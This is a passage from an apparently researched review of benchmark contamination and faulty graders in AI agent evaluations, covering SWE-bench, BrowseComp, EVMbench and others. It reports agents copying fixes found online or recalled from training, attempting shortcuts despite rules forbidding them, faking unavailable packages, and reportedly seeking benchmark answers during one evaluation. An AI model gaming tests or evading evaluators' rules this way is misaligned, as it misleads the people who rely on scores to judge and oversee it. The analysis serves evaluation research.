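The usual protections had limited effect. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA were behind access controls on Hugging Face, but people with access uploaded open copies. The datasets also contained *canary strings*, unique pieces of text that let developers recognise a benchmark and exclude it from training data, but some of the people who copied the datasets removed the strings.

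In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish between search results that point to a benchmark, pages that contain the question or its source, and pages that contain both the question and the answer. They ran Tongyi Deep Research, an open search agent, on six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, which comes from medical entrance exams and has many copies online, the agent found the answer online for 24% of the questions. When the agent found an explicit answer, it usually adopted that answer. Search results that only pointed to a benchmark were associated with higher accuracy on four of the six sets and lower accuracy on the other two.

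Wang and colleagues estimate the inflation at up to 4%, with the largest effect on a set of 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. That is about the difference between the agent's accuracy on all the questions, 24.8%, and its accuracy on those where it found no benchmark material, 20.8%. But the two groups of questions may differ in difficulty, and the researchers detected an explicit answer for only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most two points to overall accuracy. The 4% therefore probably overestimates how much copied answers contributed, unless the detector missed several cases.

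In medical benchmarks too, an agent can find many of the answers online without scoring much higher. Wang and colleagues gave Gemini Deep Research 100 questions from MedQA, which is based on the US medical licensing exam. For 60 of them, it visited pages containing both the question and the answer. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, because the model already knew nearly all the answers. Another agent, Valyu, had no leaks on MedQA, apparently because it searched a restricted set of sources such as PubMed, a database of medical research. But its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from articles in that database.

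### Anthropic's correction to BrowseComp

Some evaluations need web access. The 1,266 questions in BrowseComp, for example, test whether an agent can find obscure information online. Even so, MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of them without search tools in a study reported by The Decoder, an AI news site. An evaluator who leaves the web open has to distinguish pages that contain evidence from pages that publish the benchmark's answers.

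Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports corrected scores after the company improved its detection of answers found online. In March 2026, the new checks flagged 11 questions that a team of agents running the model had solved in an unintended way. Anthropic blocked the leaking sources and reran those questions. Eight of the 11 answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. The checks flagged three more cases for a single agent. Anthropic marked them wrong, which lowered that score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

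Both scores fell by three questions, but a rerun estimates what the agent can do without the leak, while marking an answer wrong denies the agent credit because of how it got the answer. If Anthropic had marked all 11 of the team's flagged answers wrong, the score would have been 85.94%. Either rule is defensible, but a company that reruns the flagged questions for its own model and marks a competitor's flagged answers wrong would give itself an advantage.

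The episode also shows the limits of blocklists, because Anthropic already had one and its first round of checks had missed these cases. For Humanity's Last Exam, it used a blocklist for both searching and opening pages. A second Claude model then read every transcript, and staff reviewed the ones it flagged. A later check still found three more cases, which lowered that score from 53.1% to 53.0%. These corrections are far smaller than the falls in Cursor's study, but they apply to runs in which Anthropic had already tried to keep the answers out.

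### Whether agents should have the web

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* recommends turning web tools off for bugs that someone has already fixed, unless the benchmark is meant to test the use of those tools. The bug report usually contains enough detail, such as a function name or an issue number, to find the fix in one search. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) adopts the same policy but acknowledges that some issues link to other pages or to images, so an agent without web access may not see everything the person who fixed the bug saw.

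Adams and colleagues argue that blocking the web altogether makes evaluations too unlike real work, where searching for context is a vital skill. Programmers read documentation and the source code of packages they depend on. Some tasks also need the network, such as the one with the *Zork* video.

Adams and colleagues describe a case in which it is hard to say whether an agent cheated. In the Terminal-Bench task `path-tracing-reverse`, an agent searched for similar problems and found smallpt, a small program that renders images by simulating the paths of light. The task's author had drawn on smallpt, but it was not the solution. Adams and colleagues consider connecting a new problem to a solved one an important engineering skill, and don't think this search can be dismissed as cheating. A person given the same task could have found the same page and would still have had work to do.

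An agent given a historical task should have the web as it stood when the work began, if the standard is what a person would have known. Han and colleagues' date limit approximates this, but it depends on the search company's information about when each page appeared, and pages with missing dates can still appear in the results. Wang and colleagues recommend giving every agent the same closed collection of sources. That makes results easier to compare, though searching such a collection may be easier than searching the whole web.

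There is little evidence on how much coding agents' scores fall when evaluators cut off network access. DeepSWE is useful for measuring this because its tasks have no published fixes. When Ludwig and colleagues told agents not to use shortcuts and then cut off network access as well, one model's score rose by 0.3 points, another's rose by 5.0 and the third's fell by 1.2. With 113 tasks and three attempts at each, changes of this size could be due to chance. The results show no consistent drop in scores, but they cover only tasks that an agent can complete from the files it receives.

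Blocking can also break the harness. Adams and colleagues found that setup and grading needed GitHub to install software, even when the agent did not. Dan and colleagues solved this by keeping the network open during setup and grading, but letting the agent's environment reach only the service that runs the model while the agent works. In that closed environment, Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks in their revised benchmark. With the network open, 5% of its runs had contacted code-hosting sites. That is far below the 57% of Opus 4.8 runs in which Jain's auditor found web retrieval, though the tasks and harness were different, and a run can contact a site without copying a fix from it.

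Some agents made fake versions of packages they could not download because the network was closed. The fakes passed in the agents' own environments but failed when the harness applied the agents' patches to a clean copy.

An open network can also cause harm outside the evaluation. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a security incident involving Hugging Face during a model evaluation (OpenAI, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's models had been looking for benchmark answers.

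### Rules and private tasks

A less restrictive option is to leave the web open and tell the agent what it may not look up. Adams and colleagues found that such a rule reduced copying on SWE-Bench Pro but did not end it. They also report that the team behind Harbor saw drastic drops in cheating on Terminal-Bench 2.0 after adding a similar instruction.

Ludwig and colleagues tested a much longer rule, which listed forbidden sources and warned that the evaluators would discard any solution based on outside help. Without the rule, the judging models found attempts to reach the original project online in 30% to 68% of runs on SWE-bench Multilingual with the network open, depending on the model. With the rule, they found such attempts in at most 0.2% of runs. Nearly all the remaining shortcuts involved memory. The result could differ from Poolside's because the wording was stronger or because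 Poolside used a model version especially prone to copying.

The rule may have worked less well than those figures suggest. For one model, two of the researchers read transcripts from 100 tasks. With the rule in place and the network open, they found successful shortcuts in 33% of the runs, while the judging models found them in 10%. The sample favoured tasks whose results varied between conditions, so the 33% does not apply to the whole benchmark, but it gives reason to doubt that the rule nearly eliminated cheating. A rule also makes the score depend partly on obedience, because two equally skilled agents will get different scores if one follows the rule and the other ignores it.

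Privately written tasks avoid the conflict more fully, because an agent can use the web freely when nobody has published the answer. Agents still attempted a shortcut in 56% to 89% of runs when Ludwig and colleagues tested them on DeepSWE with the ordinary prompt and an open network. They passed with the help of a shortcut in only 3% to 8% of runs, compared with 36% to 72% on SWE-bench Multilingual.

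This protection lasts only while the answers stay private. Keeping the tasks private as well makes it harder for outsiders to check them for other faults, especially when the company that owns the benchmark also sells one of the models. DeepSWE's tasks are public, so outsiders can examine them, but anyone can now post solutions online.

Switching to original tasks can also change a ranking for reasons unrelated to leakage. In June 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents because some models had copied fixes from project histories. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which had 73. GPT-5.5 had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests.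 Copying by its rivals would not explain such a low score. The two benchmarks have different tasks and graders, and OpenAI's review found that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were faulty, some because their tests rejected working solutions.

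## Answers remembered from training

Sealing a run does not help if the answer was in the model's training data. Developers train language models on huge amounts of public text and code. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts that material well, and some passages can be recovered from the weights afterwards.

Models are especially likely to have seen the answers to tasks from public repositories during training, because copies of the fixes are widespread. A developer could remove every copy of SWE-bench from the training data and still train on Django, a popular web framework whose current code contains many of the fixes that the benchmark's tasks require.

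### OpenAI's probe of three models

In February 2026 OpenAI published an attempt to extract such memories. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had the task's identifier, description, gold patch and hidden tests. Over 15 turns it could change its questions, the other model's standing instructions and even the opening words of that model's reply. After each turn, a judging model rated how much new task-specific detail had appeared, from "none" to "strong". A second judge checked whether GPT-5 had given away the answer in the strong cases. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the strong examples that the company published.

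Given only the identifier django-11099, Gemini produced the task description and the fix, a small change to the pattern that checks usernames, with the right line numbers. Opus 4.5 named the file and function behind an Astropy task and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Given part of one sentence from another Django issue, GPT-5.2 supplied the class, the method and the new condition. It put the condition two lines too early, before the code that looks for the username under another name, so its version would reject some valid logins, though OpenAI calls it the exact gold patch.

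The examples show that all three models had seen at least some of the material, but not how many points memory adds to a score. OpenAI does not say how many tasks are affected, and even that count would not establish the effect on scores. A model that can recite a one-line fix might also have been able to write it without having seen it, and an agent working on a task is not prompted to recall the benchmark. Memory may also help a model that cannot recite a patch, by letting it find the right function sooner.

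Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured rates of leakage on SWE-bench Verified in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. Human experts showed each model a task's identifier and a little of the issue, then revealed more of the issue round by round and checked whether the answers contained details not yet shown. Every model showed evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks. That figure includes cases where the model only named an affected file or function, which general knowledge of the project might explain. Models recalled patch lines or test details on more than 18% of the tasks, which is harder to explain that way.

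### Memory and unstated requirements

Memory helps a model most when the tests require something that the instruction leaves out. In django-14725, the hidden tests use a new parameter, `edit_only`, but the instruction does not require that name. A programmer who solved the problem with a different name would fail. GPT-5.2 passed, and in its written reasoning it recalled that Django had added an `edit_only` parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. It did not need to remember the patch, because the release notes contain the name.

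This was one of 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved even though OpenAI had judged them almost impossible. They make up 6.2% of the benchmark, slightly more than the 6.0 points by which the best published score had risen in the previous six months. The 6.2% doesn't measure how much memory contributed, because some of the passes may have been lucky guesses at an obvious name, and memory can also help on tasks with fair tests. But the comparison shows how the unfairness OpenAI found in many tests can create an apparent difference in skill, since an unfair test fails most agents but passes one that remembers the project's later history.

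Compagna (2026), in *Claude Fable 5*, describes how the security company Endor Labs ran that model on 200 tasks that involve repairing security flaws. Some of the tasks have tests so closely tied to the original fix that honest repairs tend to fail them. The company leaves these tasks out of its adjusted scores but keeps running them, because a pass suggests that the model knew the fix. Its checks attributed 33 of the 200 attempts to memory, including five on these tasks. In one attempt, the model reproduced 34 lines of a NumPy fix exactly, including the comments. In another, it cited a security flaw's public catalogue number, although that number appeared nowhere in the task or the code.

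Signs like these are good evidence that a model has seen a fix, but they don't show that it needed the fix to solve the task. Anthropic describes a case in which its Claude Mythos Preview model derived, built and tested its own solution, then seemed to recall the human-written one and submitted a patch with the same helper functions as that one.

Memory may help less when the instruction states everything the grader checks. *E2E-SWE* (2026) has agents rebuild 186 public projects from written specifications and grades them with new tests that reviewers compared with those specifications. On 24 to 30 tasks each, three Claude models wrote code in which more than half of the 12-token sequences also appeared in the original project (a token is a word or part of one). One model's pass rate was 0.6 points lower on those tasks than on the rest, and the other two models' rates were 5.3 and 9.6 points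 higher. With so few high-overlap tasks, chance could account for all three differences, but if memory had made a pass nearly certain, the gaps would have been much larger.

### Finding the faulty file without the code

Researchers outside the AI companies usually cannot search the training data, so they look for things a model should not be able to do without having seen the task. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models the name of a project and the text of an issue, with no code or list of files, and asked which file needed changing. OpenAI's o3 named the right file for 76% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, 59% of a set of mostly newer issues from the same projects, and 55% of issues from other popular Python projects.

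The middle figure matters most because most of the drop came on newer issues from the same 12 projects. If o3 simply knew these projects well, it should have done almost as well on those issues as on the older ones. Some issues mention the file's path, but the three figures were still 70%, 50% and 47% with those issues removed. However, newer issues can involve code written after training, so a model might do worse on them without having memorised the older tasks.

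The researchers also removed the functions that each fix had changed and asked the models to rewrite them from the issue and the rest of the file. On SWE-bench Verified, 34.9% of the five-token sequences Claude 4 Opus wrote matched the human version, compared with 18.2% on newer issues from the same projects. In a third test, the researchers showed the models the lines just before a change and asked them to continue. Claude 4 Opus reproduced at least one changed passage exactly in 31.6% of tasks. This test had no comparison set, and a passage can be a single line that a good programmer would guess.

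Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2026), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, repeated the file-finding test with two Claude models and a stricter standard, under which the model had to name every file that the fix had changed. BeetleBox and SWE-rebench are other collections of issues from public projects. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when it saw only the issue:

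| Source of the issues | Named every changed file | Named at least one |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.0% | 72.8% |
| BeetleBox | 12.2% | 43.0% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 | 17.4% | 34.9% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 | 12.0% | 34.0% |

The second column is the fairer comparison, and there the model does about twice as well on SWE-bench Verified as on the other sets. In the first column, its rate on SWE-bench Verified is about four to five times the others, but that column requires naming every file, which is harder when a fix touches several. The large gaps between the two columns in the lower rows suggest that such fixes were common in the comparison sets.

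### Disguising the repository

These tests show that models know things about the tasks, but not whether that knowledge helps an agent pass. To find out, Chen and colleagues ran agents on altered versions of the tasks. They reworded the issue, renamed the project's files, classes and functions (Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordered the code within files, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it did. A translator converted the agent's commands back to the real names. The researchers ran the project's tests on each reordered or rewritten version to confirm that the bug was still there and everything else still worked.

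With all the changes, GPT-5.1 fell from 44.6% to 36.2%, GPT-5.4-mini from 46.8% to 35.6% and DeepSeek-v4-Flash from 72.8% to 66.8%. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, which ran only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, fell from 56.7% to 42.3%. Rewording the issue had little or no effect. Renaming alone lowered the first three models' scores by between 6.0 and 7.4 points.

Chen and colleagues tested whether disguising a repository simply makes its tasks harder, since good names help anyone read code. They used 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model scored 17.3% with and without the disguise, and the disguise increased its number of actions by only 8%, compared with 76% on SWE-bench Verified. This control is useful but small. The model solved 19 tasks each time, and a loss in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, which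 chance could hide.

The drop of 6 to 14 points is therefore best read as the benefit of already knowing a project's layout and vocabulary, as well as remembering particular fixes. A Django maintainer choosing a model would want that familiarity counted, but a firm with private code would not, because no model has seen its repository.

Anthropic tried to isolate the effect of memorised patches in its system card for Mythos Preview. A Claude model compared each patch with the human fix and estimated the probability that the patch was memorised, ignoring similarities that any competent solution would share. Anthropic then removed every task on which any model's attempt looked suspicious. At its main setting, which removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in three SWE-bench benchmarks, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. The original leads were between 9.5 and 24.4 points,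 so memorised patches do not explain most of the improvement. However, the filter could easily miss a remembered parameter name, and comparing two models gives little indication of how much memory raises both scores.

### The dispute over EVMbench

The same problem affects security evaluations. OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security company OtterSec released EVMbench in February 2026. It tests whether agents can find, repair and exploit flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. Its 120 flaws come from 40 past audits, and agents have no web access while they work.

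OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, objected that this stops agents from looking up answers but not from recalling them from training. Most of the audit reports were public in 2024 and 2025, and the best models' training data ran to the middle of 2025 or later. The benchmark includes a canary string, but the original reports were already online without one.

OpenZeppelin showed that models could have seen the answers, but did not show that they used them. To look for evidence of this, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, tested agents on 22 real attacks that took place after every tested model's release. The best agent found 65% of the flaws, compared with 47.5% for the best agent in their study on EVMbench. However, none of 110 attempts to carry out an attack succeeded, whereas the best agent in the original EVMbench study exploited 72.2% of a selected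 set of flaws.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of memory. Each new task has one flaw, while an EVMbench repository usually has several. The new exploit tasks also require the agent to read the state of a copied blockchain, obtain the necessary tokens and make a profit without hints. Comparing old and new audits within EVMbench would isolate the effect better, but only about four of its 40 audits date from after August 2025. OpenZeppelin examined those recent audits and concluded that at least four of their supposedly serious flaws could not be exploited.

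### What the remedies cost

Fresh tasks give the clearest protection, but only until they could appear in a model's training data. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1 on 49 mathematics problems from papers posted in June 2026, the latest release of a monthly benchmark. The model's training data ran to the same month, so the company could not rule out an overlap. A benchmark that changes every month also makes new models hard to compare with old ones unless someone reruns the old ones. New tasks have also had less scrutiny, as the recent EVMbench audits show.

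Private tasks stay useful for longer. OpenAI recommends them and cites GDPval, for which professionals write tasks in their own fields and trained reviewers grade the results. OpenAI acknowledges that this approach takes a lot of resources. For published datasets, it suggests password protection.

Canary strings take almost no effort to add, but they work only if developers filter for them, and they cannot cover the project a task came from. A developer could exclude all of Django from training, but the model would then know less about Django, which few customers would want.

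Altering existing tasks keeps them realistic but makes them more expensive to run. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, agents read between 2.4 and 3.6 times as many tokens in the disguised SWE-bench repositories as in the originals. Someone also has to check that each altered task is equivalent to the original. Anthropic altered and checked 100 questions by hand from CharXiv, a test of reading scientific charts. One change was to ask for the second-lowest line instead of the second-highest. Most of CharXiv's questions and answers were in the training data, yet Mythos Preview scored higher on the altered questions than on the originals. Unless the altered questions were easier, memory added little to its score on the originals. For MMMU-Pro, a test based on exam and textbook material, Anthropic could not write enough equivalent questions and left the result out.

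A builder can also make the answer impossible to know in advance. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents retain information between sessions, makes some answers depend on random strings that the agent receives in an earlier session and that no training data can contain. This method suits a test of retention better than a test of bug fixing, where the right answer depends on how the program should behave. It also doesn't prevent a leak when a builder leaves the reference solution in the environment, which is an older problem.

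## Graders that reject correct work

Memory helps most with unfair tests, which are common in coding benchmarks because the benchmarks reuse tests that maintainers wrote for one fix. A maintainer knows which functions the fix added and what messages it prints, and has no reason to allow for other solutions. A correct solution can therefore fail because it doesn't match the original programmer's incidental choices.

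In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) consider tests too strict if they would fail a correct fix by a competent developer who works in the repository and has read the instruction, but has seen neither the tests nor the original fix. In the SWE-bench Verified task django-16667, for example, the agent has to stop a date field on a web form from crashing when someone submits an enormous year. The hidden test requires the field to return the exact text "0-0-0". A fix that returns the submitted values, as the same code already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

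### Four ways to fail a correct solution

An *overly strict test* requires the agent to do the work in a particular way. OpenAI gives the example of pylint-4551, a task from a tool that checks Python code and can also draw diagrams of it. A user wants the diagrams to show type hints, which label the kind of value a variable holds. The human fix put part of this work in a new function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name, but the name isn't in the instruction. If an agent writes the same logic under another name, the import fails before any test in the file runs, even if the diagrams are correct.

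An *unstated requirement* is work that the tests check but the instruction doesn't ask for. In sympy-18199, a task from an algebra library, the function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers whose *n*th power leaves a given remainder when divided by *p*. The instruction describes a bug that makes the function miss the answer zero in certain cases. The original pull request fixed that bug and two others, and also made the function work when *p* is not prime. The benchmark took its instruction from one of the three issues but its tests from the whole pull request. OpenAI found that models often fixed the bug in the instruction but failed the tests for the other two.

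OpenAI at first called strict tests "narrow" and tests of unrequested functions "wide", which was confusing because both reject correct work. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI's July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro, renames these categories "overly strict tests" and "underspecified prompts". The second new name places the fault in the prompt instead of the tests. Either view can be right, since a builder can fix the mismatch by deleting the extra tests or by asking for the extra functions in the prompt.

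Tests can reject correct work over very small unstated requirements. In a SWE-Bench Pro task from the security scanner vuls, two agent setups followed the instruction to use a folder's name and reported `Sample.app`. The test expected `Sample`, because the reference solution removes the `.app` ending. Dan and colleagues counted unstated requirements as the main fault in 141 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the same fault in Terminal-Bench, where a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests required it to be in a particular place.

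A *misleading instruction* causes an agent to fail for doing what it was told. One SWE-Bench Pro task, which The Decoder traces to the OpenLibrary project, involves turning a book's table of contents into plain text. The instruction specifies the exact spacing and shows one space before the first vertical bar, but the hidden tests require two, so an agent that follows the examples exactly will fail. Anthropic reports a similar problem in tasks from METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. In some of these tasks, the instructions were to reach a stated score, but the grader required a higher one. Claude models lost credit for stopping at the target, while models that ignored it did better.

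*Over-exact answer matching* is most common when a grader compares an answer with a key instead of running code. The agent's answer may be right but have fewer decimal places, use a fraction instead of a percentage, or list rows in a different order. In one case Anthropic cites, a grader rejected 96.12 because the key had 96.124991….

### OpenAI's audits

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to remove such faults. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 reviewers rated instructions and tests on a scale from 0 to 3, and a single rating of 2 or 3 excluded a task. Reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for unfair tests and 38.3% for vague instructions, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in all. One rejected task, scikit-learn-14520, required a warning whose exact wording the maintainers had agreed on in a discussion the agent could not see.

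GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the screened one. Some of that increase came from a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening removed impossible tasks.

The screening missed many faults. For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on the benchmark and selected the 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks: 35.5% had overly strict tests, 18.8% had tests of unrequested functions, and 5.1% had other problems.

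OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and found about 82 faulty, which is 59.4% of the audited tasks and 16.4% of the benchmark. The 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model had trouble with, and unfair tests are one cause of such trouble. The 16.4% is a minimum, because nobody reviewed the other 362 tasks. Solutions by o3 usually pass their tests, but those tests might still reject a different correct solution.

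If no agent could pass any of the 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so most of the apparent room for improvement may have been tasks that no agent could solve fairly. An agent could still score above 83.6%, because memory apparently helped GPT-5.2 pass some tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing the benchmark a few months later. It ran an automated filter on the instructions, tests and failed attempts for all 731 public tasks, which flagged 286 for further review. In one review, AI agents examined each flagged task several times with access to its repository, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. In a second review, five engineers judged each flagged task from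 the instruction, tests and reference solution before seeing the automated analysis, and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

OpenAI's estimate of about 30% is the average of the two reviews' figures. Both reviews began with the same 286 tasks, so they are not fully independent, and neither could find faults in tasks that the filter had passed. Where the agents had assigned a fault category, the engineers' labels agreed 74% of the time.

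### How models pass broken tasks

By the time of that audit, the best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. With 30% of the tasks broken, a model can score that high only by passing some of the broken ones. A score of 80.3% means about 587 passes and 144 failures. Even if all 144 failures were on broken tasks, the model must have passed at least 56 of the 200 that the agent review found, or 105 of the 249 that the engineers found.

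Some broken tasks are too easy because their tests check too little, so incomplete work can pass. This was the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agent review, and in 9.4% according to the engineers. Excluding these tasks leaves about 170 broken tasks from the agent review and 180 from the engineers' review, all with faults that can lead to false rejections. The model failed only 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 26 to 36 of the remaining broken ones.

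A model can pass a strict test by making the same choices as the maintainer, whether by luck, by following the style of nearby code, by remembering the fix or by looking it up. OpenAI found fewer signs of memorised answers in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word, which makes lookup a more likely explanation for this benchmark. Opus 4.8 scored 73.0% in Cursor's sealed runs, so it failed about 197 tasks. That is enough to include every task with a strict test or a faulty instruction, but the totals don't show whether those were the tasks it failed.

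### Regrading failed patches

A failed patch may be wrong, or it may be a correct solution that the tests rejected. Reviewers usually have to read the patch to decide which. Aggarwal and Hu also had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's instruction and hidden tests and rate how far the tests went beyond the instruction. They counted a task as overspecified only if both models flagged it. In a trial on tasks with known answers, this method caught 89% of the overspecified tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Both groups consisted of clear cases, so accuracy on borderline tasks is probably lower.

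Aggarwal and Hu flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. On average, the 30 highest-scoring entries on the public leaderboard solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Opus 5.5 then rewrote the tests for the flagged tasks to remove requirements that the instructions did not specify. Each rewritten test still had to fail on the unfixed code and pass on both the human fix and the patches that had passed before. When Aggarwal and Hu reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the new behaviour, 61% passed.

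In pylint-4661, a user wants the program to store its data according to a common standard and names the standard's data folder, `~/.local/share`. The hidden test requires a cache folder instead. None of the 30 entries passed the original test, but all 30 passed the rewritten one.

However, any weaker test will pass more patches, including wrong ones. When Aggarwal and Hu made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of those passes came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a closely related one. Some of the 61% are probably wrong in the same way. The rewriting model was also one of the two judges, so its loosening of the flagged tests is not independent evidence that they were unfair.

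If all these passes counted, each of the 30 entries would gain between 33 and 60 solved tasks. An entry running GPT-5.2 would gain the most and move from 23rd place to 14th, and the two entries tied for first would drop to third and fourth. Assuming the patches already counted as solved were all correct, the false rejection rate *r* would range from about 8% to 14%. These are upper limits, but they suggest that even tests without leaked answers can wrongly reject some agents' work more often than others', because those agents make the maintainer's choices less often.

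Estimates of how many tasks have this kind of fault vary widely. Brand and Denain (2025) give the lowest in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* They examined 40 tasks that none of five leading agents had solved, judged 14 invalid and extrapolated from that result.

| Audit | Benchmark | What counted as a fault | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain | SWE-bench Verified | Unclear issue or overly restrictive tests | 5–10% |
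| OpenAI, February 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | Fault that makes the task nearly impossible | At least 16% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | SWE-bench Verified | Some reasonable fix would fail | 23% |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | SWE-Bench Pro | Any serious fault, including weak tests | 27–34% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | SWE-Bench Pro | Some reasonable fix would fail | 35% |

Much of the variation comes from the standard used to judge a task. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flag a task if its test would reject one reasonable fix, even when most developers would have written what the test expects. A task can therefore be unfair by this standard even though nearly every agent passes it.

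Efforts to catch wrong patches can also make tests too strict. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), *SWE-ABS* added tests to SWE-bench Verified, checked all 500 tasks, and found 53 whose new tests depended on details of the reference solution. It revised or removed those tests before its main evaluation.

### Data and science tasks

ELT-Bench tests whether agents can build data pipelines that collect data from several sources, load it into one database and transform it into tables for analysis. The grader compares each column with an answer key and passes a table only if its columns match. With SWE-Agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, 46 of 203 tables passed (22.7%), which is surprisingly low given that the model loaded the data correctly in 96 of the 100 tasks.

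Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues (2026), in *ELT-Bench-Verified*, investigated the 81 tasks in which the agent produced tables but failed the comparison. For each of 660 mismatched columns, a second model tried to work out which database query would reproduce the expected values. A data engineer then read its reports and decided whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. The benchmark was at fault in 218 columns:

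- In 156, the agent's values were equivalent to the key. For a country's growth rate, the agent gave 0.0441 and the key had 4.41, the same figure as a percentage. All 178 countries with a value failed for this reason.
- In 32, the instruction was ambiguous. One column asked for matches won "in the 2010 season", and football seasons span two years. The agent chose 2009/2010, but the key used 2010/2011.
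- In 30, no reasonable query gave the expected values. One key identified a website's "most influential user" as anyone with a reputation score of exactly 995, which ranked about 306th.

After Zanoli and colleagues made the comparison more flexible and removed the 30 unusable columns, the same agent passed 66 tables, or 32.5%. They also report that 82.7% of the 81 failed tasks had at least one benchmark fault, but that figure exaggerates the effect. Most of those tasks also contained agent errors, and only 12 failed entirely because of the benchmark. The audit examined only mismatches, so it could raise the agent's score but could not find wrong columns that had passed.

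Three data engineers each wrote queries for the 30 unusable columns, working from the instruction alone. On average, two engineers agreed on only 57.8% of the columns. If one engineer's answers had replaced the old answer key, the grader would still have rejected work from the other two. Anthropic recommends a similar check for any task, in which two experts working separately should reach the same verdict on whether an answer passes.

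CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from the original code and data. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% after researchers fixed grading faults and used a less restrictive scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 account by the benchmark's developers, separates the two effects. Switching to Claude Code as the scaffold raised the score to 78%. The other 17 points came from grading corrections. The developers accepted the agent's answers on eight tasks and dropped a ninth because its dataset was no longer online.

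Some of the errors came from a sensible attempt to allow for small variations. The developers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a 95% prediction interval calculated from the spread of the results. With three runs, the standard formula accepts answers within about five standard deviations of the mean. But if all three runs give exactly the same number, the standard deviation is zero, so the grader rejects an answer that differs only by rounding.

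These faults had little effect when the best agents scored about 20%, because few answers were good enough for the grader to reject unfairly. Later agents performed better and sometimes used correct methods the developers had not expected. Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page now lists the benchmark as solved. The 95% score includes answers that people accepted by hand, so it is not comparable with older scores from the automatic grader.

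It is sometimes unclear whether a grader is wrong to reject an unexpected method. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ2-bench, the successor to τ-bench, after finding a loophole in the airline's rules. Anthropic considers the agent's solution better for the customer, but the airline might disagree, and the grader has to reflect someone's view of the agent's job.

Scientific tasks can have several defensible answers because experts use different models. Wu's *Hard Benchmarks Should Not Become Coding Tricks* discusses a task that required simulating photosynthesis in leaves. The hidden answer followed one established family of models, associated with Collatz and Ball-Berry, but the instruction didn't identify it. When Wu's coding agent tried other scientifically reasonable constants and formulas, some failed the grader badly.

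Wu did not want to supply the equations and constants, because that would have turned a scientific problem into a coding exercise. The proposed fix was to name the family of models and let the agent find the rest. Wu distinguishes between how hard a competent expert has to work on a task and whether the task is valid, meaning that the expert can pass it. Naming the family of models makes the task valid while still leaving the science to the agent.

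### Whether agents should have to infer requirements

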